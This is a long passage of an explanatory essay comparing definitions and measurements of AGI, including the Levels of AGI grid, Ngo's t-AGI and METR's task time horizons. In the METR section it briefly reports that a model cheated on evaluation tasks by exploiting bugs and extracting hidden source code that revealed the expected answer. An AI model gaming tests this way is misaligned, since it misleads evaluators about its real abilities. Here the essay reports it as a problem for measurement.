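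This metric gives a clear meaning to the idea that a chess computer is capable but not general, since the computer passes very hard chess tasks and fails trivial ones elsewhere. It also works for a single agent, without comparison to a population. But someone has to choose the tasks and rate their difficulty. If every task were a chess problem, Deep Blue would look highly general. Difficulty ratings are also contentious, because walking is easy for people and hard for robots, while multiplying large numbers is the reverse.

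### LeCun, Hassabis and whether humans are general

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, an AI researcher at New York University, dismissed the idea of general intelligence, arguing that human intelligence is specialised and so cannot be an example of it. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. In his view, brains are "extremely general" because, like a Turing machine, they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

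Two months later, LeCun, Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They doubt that brains are equivalent to Turing machines, and argue that it would not matter if they were, because people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. People feel general, they argue, because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. For example, they say that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because it is not especially difficult to write a program that plays far better.

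The sliver is tiny if all problems count equally. A rule that gives a yes or no answer to every 20-bit input needs a table of about a million answers, so there are about 2^1,000,000 such rules. Nearly all of them have no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to memorise most of the table. But hardly anyone would want to learn them. Counting them equally with useful problems is the same uniform averaging that makes all methods perform equally well in the no-free-lunch theorem.

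Hassabis's standard has the opposite problem of seeming to exclude nothing, because an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory can run any program, including any learning program. The practical question is how much a person or machine can learn with the resources available.

Legg and Hutter's measure gives more weight to simple environments, and they thought a person should do well in extremely simple ones. But they noted that much of the brain processes information from human senses and is "quite specialised". They suggested that a person's universal intelligence might not be very high compared with that of some learning algorithms, and said that only experiments could settle the question.

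Carlsen's example can support either side, depending on the level of performance required. Hassabis can correctly point out that people invented chess and learned to play it, though nothing in evolution prepared them for it. LeCun can also correctly point out, without contradicting Hassabis, that people never learned to play it as well as a computer.

LeCun and his co-authors propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that could adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans cannot. Their definition emphasises speed of learning, and they say it is closest to François Chollet's, which defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills. They expect the best systems to specialise, because they think an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry is unlikely to outperform specialised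 systems at either task.

By many people's standards, though, a system that could learn to beat humans at *anything* humans do would be an AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave "useful" undefined, and say that economic value or social agreement could define it. But the definition used can change which system ranks first. One system might learn new mathematics in an hour and cooking in a year, and another might do the reverse. Ranking them by speed of adaptation requires weights for mathematics and cooking, so the proposal still depends on a distribution of tasks.

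### *The Relativity of AGI*

Majumdar tries to formalize this dependence. He writes AGI(*A* | *T*, *μ*, Π, *B*) for the claim that an agent *A* is an AGI relative to a family of tasks *T*, a distribution *μ* over those tasks, a scoring rule Π and a budget *B* for resources such as computing power and time. In Legg and Hutter's formula, *μ* was a single environment. The agent has to satisfy nine axioms. The first, breadth, requires it to reach a set score on at least a fraction 1 − *δ* of tasks drawn from *μ*, where *δ* is the tolerated failure rate. Others cover adaptation, transfer between tasks, robustness and tool use.

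The theorems are less convincing than the notation, which is useful because it makes people state what they usually leave out. "This system is an AGI" is incomplete, just as "this person is tall" is without a comparison group.

Majumdar's first theorem is that an agent can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. Majumdar proves it by putting all the weight on one task that the agent does well, and then on one that it does badly. Whether an agent counts as an AGI does depend on the distribution, but a single task is not a reasonable test of generality. The proof also relies on setting thresholds between the two scores, which is not enough for the transfer and tool-use axioms because they require one version of the agent to outperform another.

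In his second theorem, on fragility, Majumdar claims that an "arbitrarily small" change in the distribution can make an agent fail the breadth axiom if there is at least one task it cannot do. But his proof requires a shift larger than *δ*. Suppose *δ* is 5% and the agent passes every task in the original distribution. Moving 1% of the weight to a task it fails lowers its success rate to 99%, still above the required 95%. A tiny shift is enough only if the agent was already close to the required success rate.

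The theorem on robustness contains an error. It states that the robustness axiom fails if a disturbance significantly lowers the agent's score on any positive share of tasks. The proof uses the inequality 1 ≤ 1 − *δ*, which is true only when *δ* is zero. For example, if the axiom allows failures on 5% of tasks and the disturbance affects 1%, the agent still satisfies the axiom.

Majumdar concludes that no program can reliably certify whether an agent is an AGI, and that an agent therefore cannot certify itself. He relies on Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. But the theorem is about programs that may run forever, and his agents all have to stay within a fixed budget. If there are finitely many tasks and each has a time limit, a certifier could in principle run the agent on all of them. Certification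 might still be impossible for some infinite families of tasks, but that would need a different proof.

Most people also don't need exact certification. If tasks are sampled independently from a fixed distribution, an agent that passes 300 in a row very probably fails less than 1% of the time. Some uncertainty remains, as with any empirical test.

Majumdar correctly shows that, for a finite list of tasks, the lowest average score any distribution can give an agent equals its score on its worst task. In the three-environment example, this minimum is 0 for the specialist and 0.5 for the even agent. Requiring a minimum score on every task would therefore give a standard of AGI that is independent of the distribution, although Majumdar concludes that no such standard can exist. He objects elsewhere that adding a single hostile task can ruin such a score. The standard is therefore harsh and still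 depends on the list of tasks, but it doesn't need weights.

Majumdar's framework also allows a middle course between one distribution and all of them. Someone could name a range of reasonable distributions, such as ones based on paid work, school subjects and household tasks, and require a system to pass under each. The result would still depend on the range, but not on the exact weights within it. Majumdar calls predictions of when AGI will arrive "category errors" if they do not specify a distribution. Such predictions are often vague, but one that names the tasks, the required scores and the budget can turn out to be right or wrong.

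## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI: separate scales for performance and generality

In Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), who include Shane Legg, rate a system on one scale for performance and another for generality. They treat autonomy separately. The framework supplies the required scores that a testable prediction about AGI has to name, but not the list of tasks, which the prediction also has to name.

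### Nine definitions and six principles

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine definitions of AGI, or of something close to it, and drew six principles from their strengths and faults.

One principle is to focus on capabilities, not processes, so an AGI need not think like a human or have any experiences. Searle's strong AI is impractical as a definition because nobody agrees on how to check whether a machine is conscious. Gubrud's definition requires machines that rival the brain in complexity, but today's language models do well without learning the way people do. Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text, does test behaviour, but in practice it mostly shows how easy people are to fool.

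A definition of AGI should also cover both generality and performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGIs because they could handle many topics, tasks and languages. Morris and colleagues reply that breadth is not enough if a model's code and mathematics are unreliable.

Under this framework, an AGI must be able to perform cognitive and metacognitive tasks. Physical skills would make a system more general but are not required, which excludes one of the five tests for AGI proposed by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Metacognitive skills, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help, are essential. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan had already included learning in his definition of AGI.

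OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues give more weight to what a system can do than to whether it is deployed, so they would credit a system with the ability to do a job even if the law reserved that job for people.

Morris and colleagues say tests should have "ecological validity", meaning they should use tasks that people value in real life, even when those are hard to score. They see some merit in a test from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, which gives an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. The test requires long, complex work, although making money is a narrow goal.

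Finally, a definition should describe the path to AGI and not just an endpoint. The framework does this with levels, like those engineers use for self-driving cars. Rival definitions can then fit at different levels, with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's at the lowest level of AGI and OpenAI's at a much higher one. The ninth definition, which Legg and Goertzel popularized, describes AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. It doesn't specify which tasks or which people, and the framework specifies only which people.

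### The grid

The framework has six levels of performance and two categories of generality. Narrow systems do a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while general systems do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues placed AI systems in the framework in 2023 and call those placements approximate.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
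|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
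| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet (artificial superintelligence) |

Levels 2 and above compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, for example, these are people who are literate and fluent in English. This restriction makes a large difference for rare skills. Suppose one adult in twenty can program, and every programmer is better at it than every non-programmer. A system that matches the median programmer then outperforms 97.5% of all adults. For a skill that nearly everyone has, comparing the system with skilled adults gives almost the same result as comparing it with all adults.

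"Competent AGI" is therefore a higher standard than it sounds. If the task list includes many specialist skills, a Competent AGI has to program, translate and give tax advice as well as a typical professional in each field, which hardly anyone can do. Genewein and colleagues set the threshold for AGI at the median human's performance, which is much easier to match in specialist work.

Morris and colleagues do not always follow their own rule of comparing a system with people who have the relevant skill. They rate DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. They also say that it may be only Competent in ordinary use, because most people struggle to write the prompts that get the best results.

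A system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, so a few very high scores do not raise the rating. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore rated the chatbots "Emerging AGI". AlphaFold predicts protein structures better than the world's top scientists, but that is its only task, so it is superhuman and narrow.

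Superintelligence is the bottom-right cell, where a system outperforms every human on a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues expect such a system to do things that no human can do, perhaps including communicating with animals, but the cell requires neither such abilities nor a large margin over humans. A system slightly better than the best individual at most tasks would qualify, even though it would fall far short of the large expert groups that Genewein and colleagues use as their standard.

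### Later ratings, and levels as floors

Newer models have received few ratings on this grid. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report that systems from around 2024 were still only Emerging AGI by its standards. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, from 2026, repeats the original placement. The label that fitted the first ChatGPT may be out of date for its successors, but finding out would require testing them on a wide range of tasks.

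Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, do not give any named model a new level. They do explain how to combine levels with jagged profiles: the AGI level is a "floor" of general capability, and spikes of higher ability rise above it. To measure the spikes, they express each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the human average:

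*z* = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

They cap *z* at 3 in either direction so that one extreme result does not outweigh the rest. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a model's *z* values across tasks. It is zero for a model with the same *z* on every task, whether that is above or below the human average.

Their worked example uses two Google models and two tests, a mathematics competition for school students and a set of visual puzzles.

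| Model | Mathematics (*z*) | Visual puzzles (*z*) | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 3 Pro is better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at both tasks and less jagged, because it improved more at the task where the older model was weak. If human scores follow a normal distribution, Gemini 2.5 Pro is at about the 98th percentile in mathematics and the 15th in visual puzzles, while Gemini 3 Pro is at about the 99th and the 68th. If the people in this comparison count as the grid's skilled adults, the lower of the two ratings rises from Emerging to Competent in one generation, although the mathematics score barely changed.

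Two tasks are far too few to rate a model's generality, and Morris and colleagues (2026) offer the numbers only to illustrate the method. The human groups also differ, since the mathematics scores come from competition entrants, who are much better at mathematics than most people. Because the index caps scores, a model 3 standard deviations above average at everything has an index of zero, and so does one that is 3 above at half the tasks and 10 above at the others. The index would therefore miss extreme superhuman ability at particular tasks, which safety researchers would especially want to know about.

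### How many tasks are "most tasks"?

A rating depends heavily on what share of tasks counts as "most". For example, a hypothetical system might attempt ten tasks and have percentile ranks among skilled adults of 99, 95, 94, 92, 91, 90, 70, 60, 40 and 10. If "most" means more than half, the system is an Expert AGI, because it reaches the 90th percentile on six tasks. If "most" means at least 80%, it is a Competent AGI, because it reaches the 50th percentile on eight tasks. If "most" means at least 90%, it is an Emerging AGI, because a Competent AGI would have to reach the 50th percentile on nine.

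Morris and colleagues do not set an exact share of tasks that a system must pass. In one place they write that it has to pass the majority of a future benchmark, and in another that the proportion will probably be very high but below 100%. They also say that a system is shown not to be an AGI at a given level if someone finds tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. A strict reading of that test would allow no exceptions for ordinary tasks. The invented system would fail it if its two weakest tasks were things most people can do.

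"Levels of AGI" also doesn't provide a list of tasks. It proposes a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, because nobody can write down everything a general intelligence might do. This makes it harder for developers to train a system for the test, but a system could lose its rating when tasks are added, even if the system itself hasn't changed. Splitting one task into several also changes the result, as with the board games in the five-domain example.

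*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices unstated: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. The grid specifies which humans. On conditions, Morris and colleagues ask whether the humans should have tools, and suggest that it depends on the task. For instance, a self-driving car should perhaps be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids. DeepMind has since begun to address which tasks to test, with ten cognitive faculties that Burnell and colleagues propose as a basis for tests.

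Excluding physical tasks also affects which abilities get attention. *Generalist Open-World Temporal Perception* (2026) criticizes working definitions of AGI for concentrating on language, mathematics, games and science, and for usually treating perception as just another domain to test. Someone who thinks perception underlies most other abilities would choose a very different list of abilities.

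These gaps matter most for borderline cases. Under any sensible list of tasks, AlphaFold is narrow and a system that outperformed every human at everything would be superintelligent. Between those extremes, two people can accept the framework and still disagree about whether a particular model is a Competent AGI.

### Two columns or five grades

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel praise the framework as a starting point, but object that generality comes in degrees and is not a yes-or-no property. They propose five grades of generality, plus a null value for systems with no ability in any domain.

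| Grade | Range of tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G.1: Single speciality | One specific task, with no transfer even to closely related domains | AlphaGo |
| G.2: Task domain mastery | A closely related set of tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3: Multiple task domain mastery | Several domains that call for different cognitive abilities | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4: Majority task domain mastery | Most domains of human cognitive work | None given |
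| G.5: Fully general | All human cognitive tasks in all domains | None given |

Waymo's car ranks above AlphaGo in generality because driving involves several related tasks, such as planning a route and avoiding obstacles, but the DeepMind grid classes both as narrow. Gato is harder to place. Its 604 tasks are a lot for the "clearly scoped" set that defines the narrow column, but most of them are games and movement problems, and the general column requires a wide range of non-physical tasks.

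The objection is right about the two columns, but the definition behind them allows for degrees of generality. It is possible to count the tasks on which a system reaches each level, so the invented system above could reach Competent on eight tasks, Expert on six and Exceptional on one. Reporting those counts would keep detail that the labels "narrow" and "general" omit.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have a finer scale for breadth than the grid does, but their five grades set no required scores, and none of their other scales compares the quality of a system's work with that of humans.

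Someone who believes in a threshold between narrow and general AI could still defend the two columns. The general column requires the ability to learn new skills, and a system that can teach itself whatever it lacks may differ in kind from one that cannot, however many tasks the second one can do. Morris and colleagues leave open whether a system should have to pass tests of learning to count as general. If so, a system could pass 95% of a benchmark and still not be general. But a system might learn some skills and not others, such as picking up a new card game in minutes but never learning to negotiate, so the learning requirement also needs a range of tasks and a standard of success.

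### Autonomy as a separate scale

A very capable system need not act on its own. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy from 0 to 5 according to how people and the AI share the work:

- **0, no AI:** a person does everything.
- **1, tool:** a person controls the task and automates small parts of it, as with a grammar checker.
- **2, consultant:** the AI does substantial work when someone asks, such as summarizing documents.
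- **3, collaborator:** the person and the AI work as equals, as when a chess player trains with a program.
- **4, expert:** the AI leads, and a person gives guidance or does some of the parts.
- **5, agent:** the AI is fully autonomous.

Higher capability "unlocks" higher autonomy but does not require it. Morris and colleagues thought in 2023 that full autonomy would probably become workable with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. Even then, people could choose less autonomy for a particular task, just as a learner driver may need an ordinary car even when self-driving cars are available.

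Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also score autonomy separately, by how far a system can act without outside direction. A more general system can be less autonomous. ChatGPT-3.5 is more general than Waymo's car, but it scores 2 for autonomy and the car scores 4.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay arguing against building AGI, the physicist Anthony Aguirre combines properties that Morris and colleagues treat separately. He defines AGI as the intersection of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, by which he means competence at cognitive tasks. A full AGI would have all three at or above the level of top humans. He recommends building "Tool AI" instead, which can be extremely capable as long as it does not combine all three and stays under human control.

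Aguirre's standard for full AGI is much higher than Competent AGI. The essay's chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?* says that no human is as intelligent as a full AGI, whose intelligence is more like that of a large group of top experts combined. In early 2025, it rated the language models o1 and Claude 3.5 as "human-competitive", and o3 with suitable tools as possibly "expert-competitive" in mathematics, programming and some sciences. The chapter also lists MuZero as general-purpose, although each trained copy of MuZero plays a single game.

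The two approaches can classify the same software differently. For example, a model might match top experts at every cognitive task but stop for human approval at each step. In the grid, it is at least an Expert AGI, because the grid classifies models by their potential. For Aguirre, the classification depends on whether "autonomy" means what the model can do alone or what it actually does alone. In the first case, it is a full AGI under supervision. In the second, it is a tool, and removing the approval step would make it an AGI without making it more skilled.

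Keeping autonomy out of the definition makes sense for measuring ability, because a system's rating then doesn't change when its permissions do. Aguirre's combination is more useful for deciding which systems to restrict, because a system that can act alone, in any domain, at expert level can do harm that a supervised one cannot. Morris and colleagues accept much of this. They assess risk by considering capability and autonomy together, and associate full autonomy with misalignment and the concentration of power.

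### AGI as a research goal

A framework that measures progress toward AGI may encourage people to pursue it. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, argues that pursuing AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. The paper identifies six "traps". One is the illusion of consensus, when people who use the same word assume they want the same thing. Another is "generality debt", when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off scientific, engineering or social decisions, such as what the tool is for. The paper finds at least eight meanings of generality in machine learning, from the variety of tasks to success on unfamiliar data. It calls for many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people, instead of one overarching goal.

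Blili-Hamelin and colleagues exempt the Levels of AGI paper from the illusion of consensus because it openly examines disagreements about the term. The charge of generality debt is harder to dismiss. A hospital that wants software to read scans can specify which scans, how accurately and for which patients. "Competent on most cognitive tasks" postpones those questions. A task list would have to answer them, and the framework doesn't have one.

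One reply is that people can measure generality without trying to maximize it. The measurement is as useful to someone who opposes AGI, as Aguirre does, as it is to someone who is building it. In the jaggedness paper, Morris and colleagues (2026) also think that a model whose floor of general ability is only Emerging is unlikely to affect society much, even if it is excellent at mathematics, because most real work also requires some planning and memory.

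They also say that uneven systems could transform parts of the economy long before any system has a high floor across all skills. That supports Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' call for specific goals and measurements, since a general level would give little warning of such changes. The reply successfully defends measuring generality, but gives no reason to make greater generality the main aim of research. Morris and colleagues (2023) do not argue at length for that aim. They note that human-level intelligence is already a north-star goal for many in the field, and set out to make it measurable.

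## Ngo's t-AGI: measuring generality by how long the work takes a human

The Levels of AGI grid compares a system with a percentile of skilled adults, but doesn't specify how much time those adults get for a task. A lawyer's first reaction to a case is much easier to beat than the opinion she writes after a week of research. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, defined a *t*-AGI as a system that outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert has only time *t* for the task.

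### From one second to one year

| Time *t* | Some of Ngo's examples |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answering trivia, recognizing objects in images, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text, common-sense reasoning, blurring an image in Photoshop |
| 1 hour | Sitting exams, diagnosing patients, giving legal opinions, learning the rules of a new game |
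| 1 day | Writing insightful essays, negotiating business deals, developing an app, reviewing scientific papers |
| 1 month | Founding a startup, supervising a large project, writing an operating system, making scientific discoveries |
| 1 year | "Basically everything" |

The table stops at a year because Ngo thinks people can almost always break longer projects into subtasks that don't require understanding the whole.

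In Ngo's definition, the time limit applies only to the humans. He explains in the comments under his post that he is comparing what AIs can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a limited time. *AI Safety 101* (2023), an introductory text that adopts his framework, gives the human and the AI the same limit. A program that needs a day to write a better legal opinion than a lawyer writes in an hour would pass Ngo's test but fail the one in *AI Safety 101*.

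Ngo chose time because he thinks staying coherent over a long task is very difficult, even for people. The longer a language model works on something, the further it gets from the situations in its training data. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and produces less data in a given period. So his choice of *t* is partly a prediction that longer tasks will be harder for machines.

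In 2023, Ngo thought existing systems were one-second AGIs, close to one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from one-hour AGIs. He guessed, very roughly, that *t* would grow tenfold every 18 months, or double every five and a half months. One commenter expected the growth to accelerate, because AIs that could do nearly every half-hour task would speed up AI research.

### Groups, and a scale that reaches superintelligence

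Ngo extends the framework to groups. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* people who work together on a task for time *t*. He usually thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outperform all of humanity working together for a year. In this framework, human-level AI and superintelligence differ only in the values of *t* and *n*. The comparison with a group resembles what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence.

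*AI Safety 101* presents (*t*, *n*)-AGI as a continuous alternative to sorting systems into AGI, superintelligence or neither. *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024), a textbook from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), also replaces the division between "narrow" and "general" with continuous curves, but with performance and generality as the axes. Its section on definitions, *Intelligence*, describes AlphaZero as outperforming 100% of humans on roughly 0.01% of cognitive tasks, and GPT-4 as outperforming about half of skilled adults on perhaps 15–20% of them. Superintelligence is where both percentages approach 100.

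Measuring these percentages would require a complete list of cognitive tasks, which nobody has. CeSIA also criticizes older definitions for ignoring systems that beat humans only for short durations, but its own axes don't include duration.

Ngo's scale accounts for task duration but can rank only broad systems. AlphaZero cannot beat experts at most cognitive tasks even when the experts have only one second, so it has no value of *t*, and neither does Deep Blue or a pocket calculator. The Atlas is better for comparing narrow systems, while *t*-AGI is better for comparing broad ones.

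### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures something similar to *t* for software work. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. One task, writing code that matches payments across time zones and currencies, took experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes, according to *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), an essay on Gary Marcus's Substack. METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task, checks the results, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%.

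The horizon measures difficulty and not how long the AI works. On tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it passes, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

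The choice of tasks also affects the estimated horizon. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January 2026, GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, although the models had not changed. METR (2026) also found that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating, meaning attempts to exploit bugs or break a task's rules. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

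In November 2026, METR published a new version that adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is secondhand and very round, so it is weak evidence for comparing models.

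### Reliability

A model's horizon is much longer at 50% success than at 80%. On METR's original suite, GPT-5's horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to a forum comment summarising METR's results (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). For Claude Opus 4.6, METR first reported 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, but it later corrected a mistake in its analysis.

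The required reliability can also change which model comes first. Before GPT-5, Grok 4 had the longest horizon at 50% reliability, at 1 hour 50 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. But at 80%, o3 and Claude 4 Opus had the longest horizon, at 20 minutes.

A simple version of METR's curve shows where the gap comes from. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

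*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

GPT-5's two horizons imply a *k* of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete 26% of eight-hour tasks, but its horizon at 99% reliability would be about 30 seconds. The 30-second figure is an extrapolation. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

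Running the model again doesn't always help. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who could recognize a correct answer and was willing to retry would therefore succeed on about two thirds of the tasks.

Ngo's definition doesn't mention reliability. A system might write better legal opinions than most lawyers on a typical day but invent a statute on one day in twenty. Whether it beats most lawyers depends on how heavily we weigh those errors, so a capability profile needs to include reliability separately from task length.

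### One model, many horizons

METR's tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a follow-up to its 2025 paper, METR compared models in other domains and found similar exponential trends but different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If horizons in another domain were 100 times shorter than in software, a model with a 12-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of about 7 minutes in that domain.

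A model's time horizon depends on the test conditions as well as the domain. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks from several domains without letting them write out their reasoning first. Under this restriction, frontier models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50% time horizon of roughly three minutes.

Horizons vary even within AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The gap between some kinds of work was larger, with a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Some of that gap may come from differences in task length, which the comparison doesn't hold constant.

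Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that such data show that benchmark horizons are badly misleading about real work. A 50% horizon of less than about four hours inside OpenAI is indeed far below a working week. Part of the gap probably reflects a stricter standard of success, since METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further, saying that METR's benchmark tells us almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He cites METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work, including that none involves dealing with other agents. Those differences are serious, but a rise from 4 minutes to 12 hours on the same kind of task is still evidence of a large improvement in software.

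### Why a software horizon is not a value of *t*

A model with a 12-hour software horizon is not a 12-hour AGI, because *t*-AGI requires success on most cognitive tasks. Suppose a model's horizons in five equally weighted domains are 12 hours, 3 hours, 30 minutes, 5 minutes and 1 minute. If "most" means three domains out of five, the model's *t* is at most 30 minutes. If it means four, *t* is at most 5 minutes. The average horizon is over three hours, but most of that comes from the best domain.

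Even 30 minutes is generous, because METR counts a task as done when the work passes a check, while Ngo requires the system to beat most experts. An essay can meet every stated requirement and still be worse than one a good writer would produce in a day. METR and Ngo also compare the system to different people. A two-hour METR task is one that a new hire or freelancer with little context could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project would often need less time.

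METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument doesn't usually take a person a week, so task length alone doesn't easily explain these failures.

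### Difficulty that isn't duration

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in the comments on Ngo's post that some tasks are quick for people only because of years of earlier learning. For example, the physicist Ed Witten could answer in one second many questions about string theory that no AI of 2023 could answer. Byrnes suggested that the human in the comparison should start with only the knowledge that is written in several places on the internet.

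Ngo replied that Byrnes's month of learning about an unfamiliar laser sensor is a one-month task, and that quizzing an AI on exactly what one expert has been studying is an unfair comparison. This is a reasonable defense of the definition, but it makes the length of a task depend on whether the time spent learning is counted. Answering Witten's question takes a second, or a career if the learning is included. Another commenter noted that learning higher mathematics from scratch, or becoming a surgeon, takes more than a year, so a one-year AGI might still be unable to learn a new profession.

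Tasks that take a human equally long can also differ greatly in difficulty for a machine. Byrnes contrasted summarizing a 10,000-page book with a month of original research on a new sensor. He expected AI to manage the summary soon, but thought the research would stay beyond language models without new algorithms. Ngo accepted that one-month tasks won't all become possible at once, but predicted that they would become possible closer together than people would otherwise expect. He added that writing a passable summary is much easier than writing a better one than a median expert could produce in a month.

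METR's way of timing people also understates the difficulty of some tasks, because it averages only successful attempts. If nine out of ten experts fail a task and the tenth finishes in an hour, it counts as a one-hour task. A puzzle that depends on one unlikely insight can therefore get the same rating as an hour of routine typing.

### Work that doesn't divide

Adding people helps only if they can share the work. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could finish them in an hour. Debugging a complicated system is harder to divide, because each fix can reveal a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

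Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If a share *s* of the work has to happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among *n* equally skilled people, the group is faster than one person by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

If *s* is 10%, this factor cannot exceed 10, however large the group. Eight billion people working for a year would then achieve what one person could in ten years, compared with eight billion years' worth of work if it divided perfectly.

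Under the same formula, the share of work that is sequential determines which of two definitions of superintelligence is harder to meet. Genewein and colleagues compare a superintelligence with tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. Suppose there are 20,000 experts, and ignore differences in skill and technology. If the work is perfectly divisible, they complete 200,000 person-years, far less than Ngo's eight billion, so Ngo's standard is harder to beat. If 10% of the work is sequential, they do about as much as one person could in a century, while Ngo's group does about as much as one person could in a decade, so Genewein and colleagues' standard is harder. Real groups also spend time coordinating, and nobody has organized eight billion people to work on one problem, so Ngo's comparison relies on a guess about how well they would cooperate.

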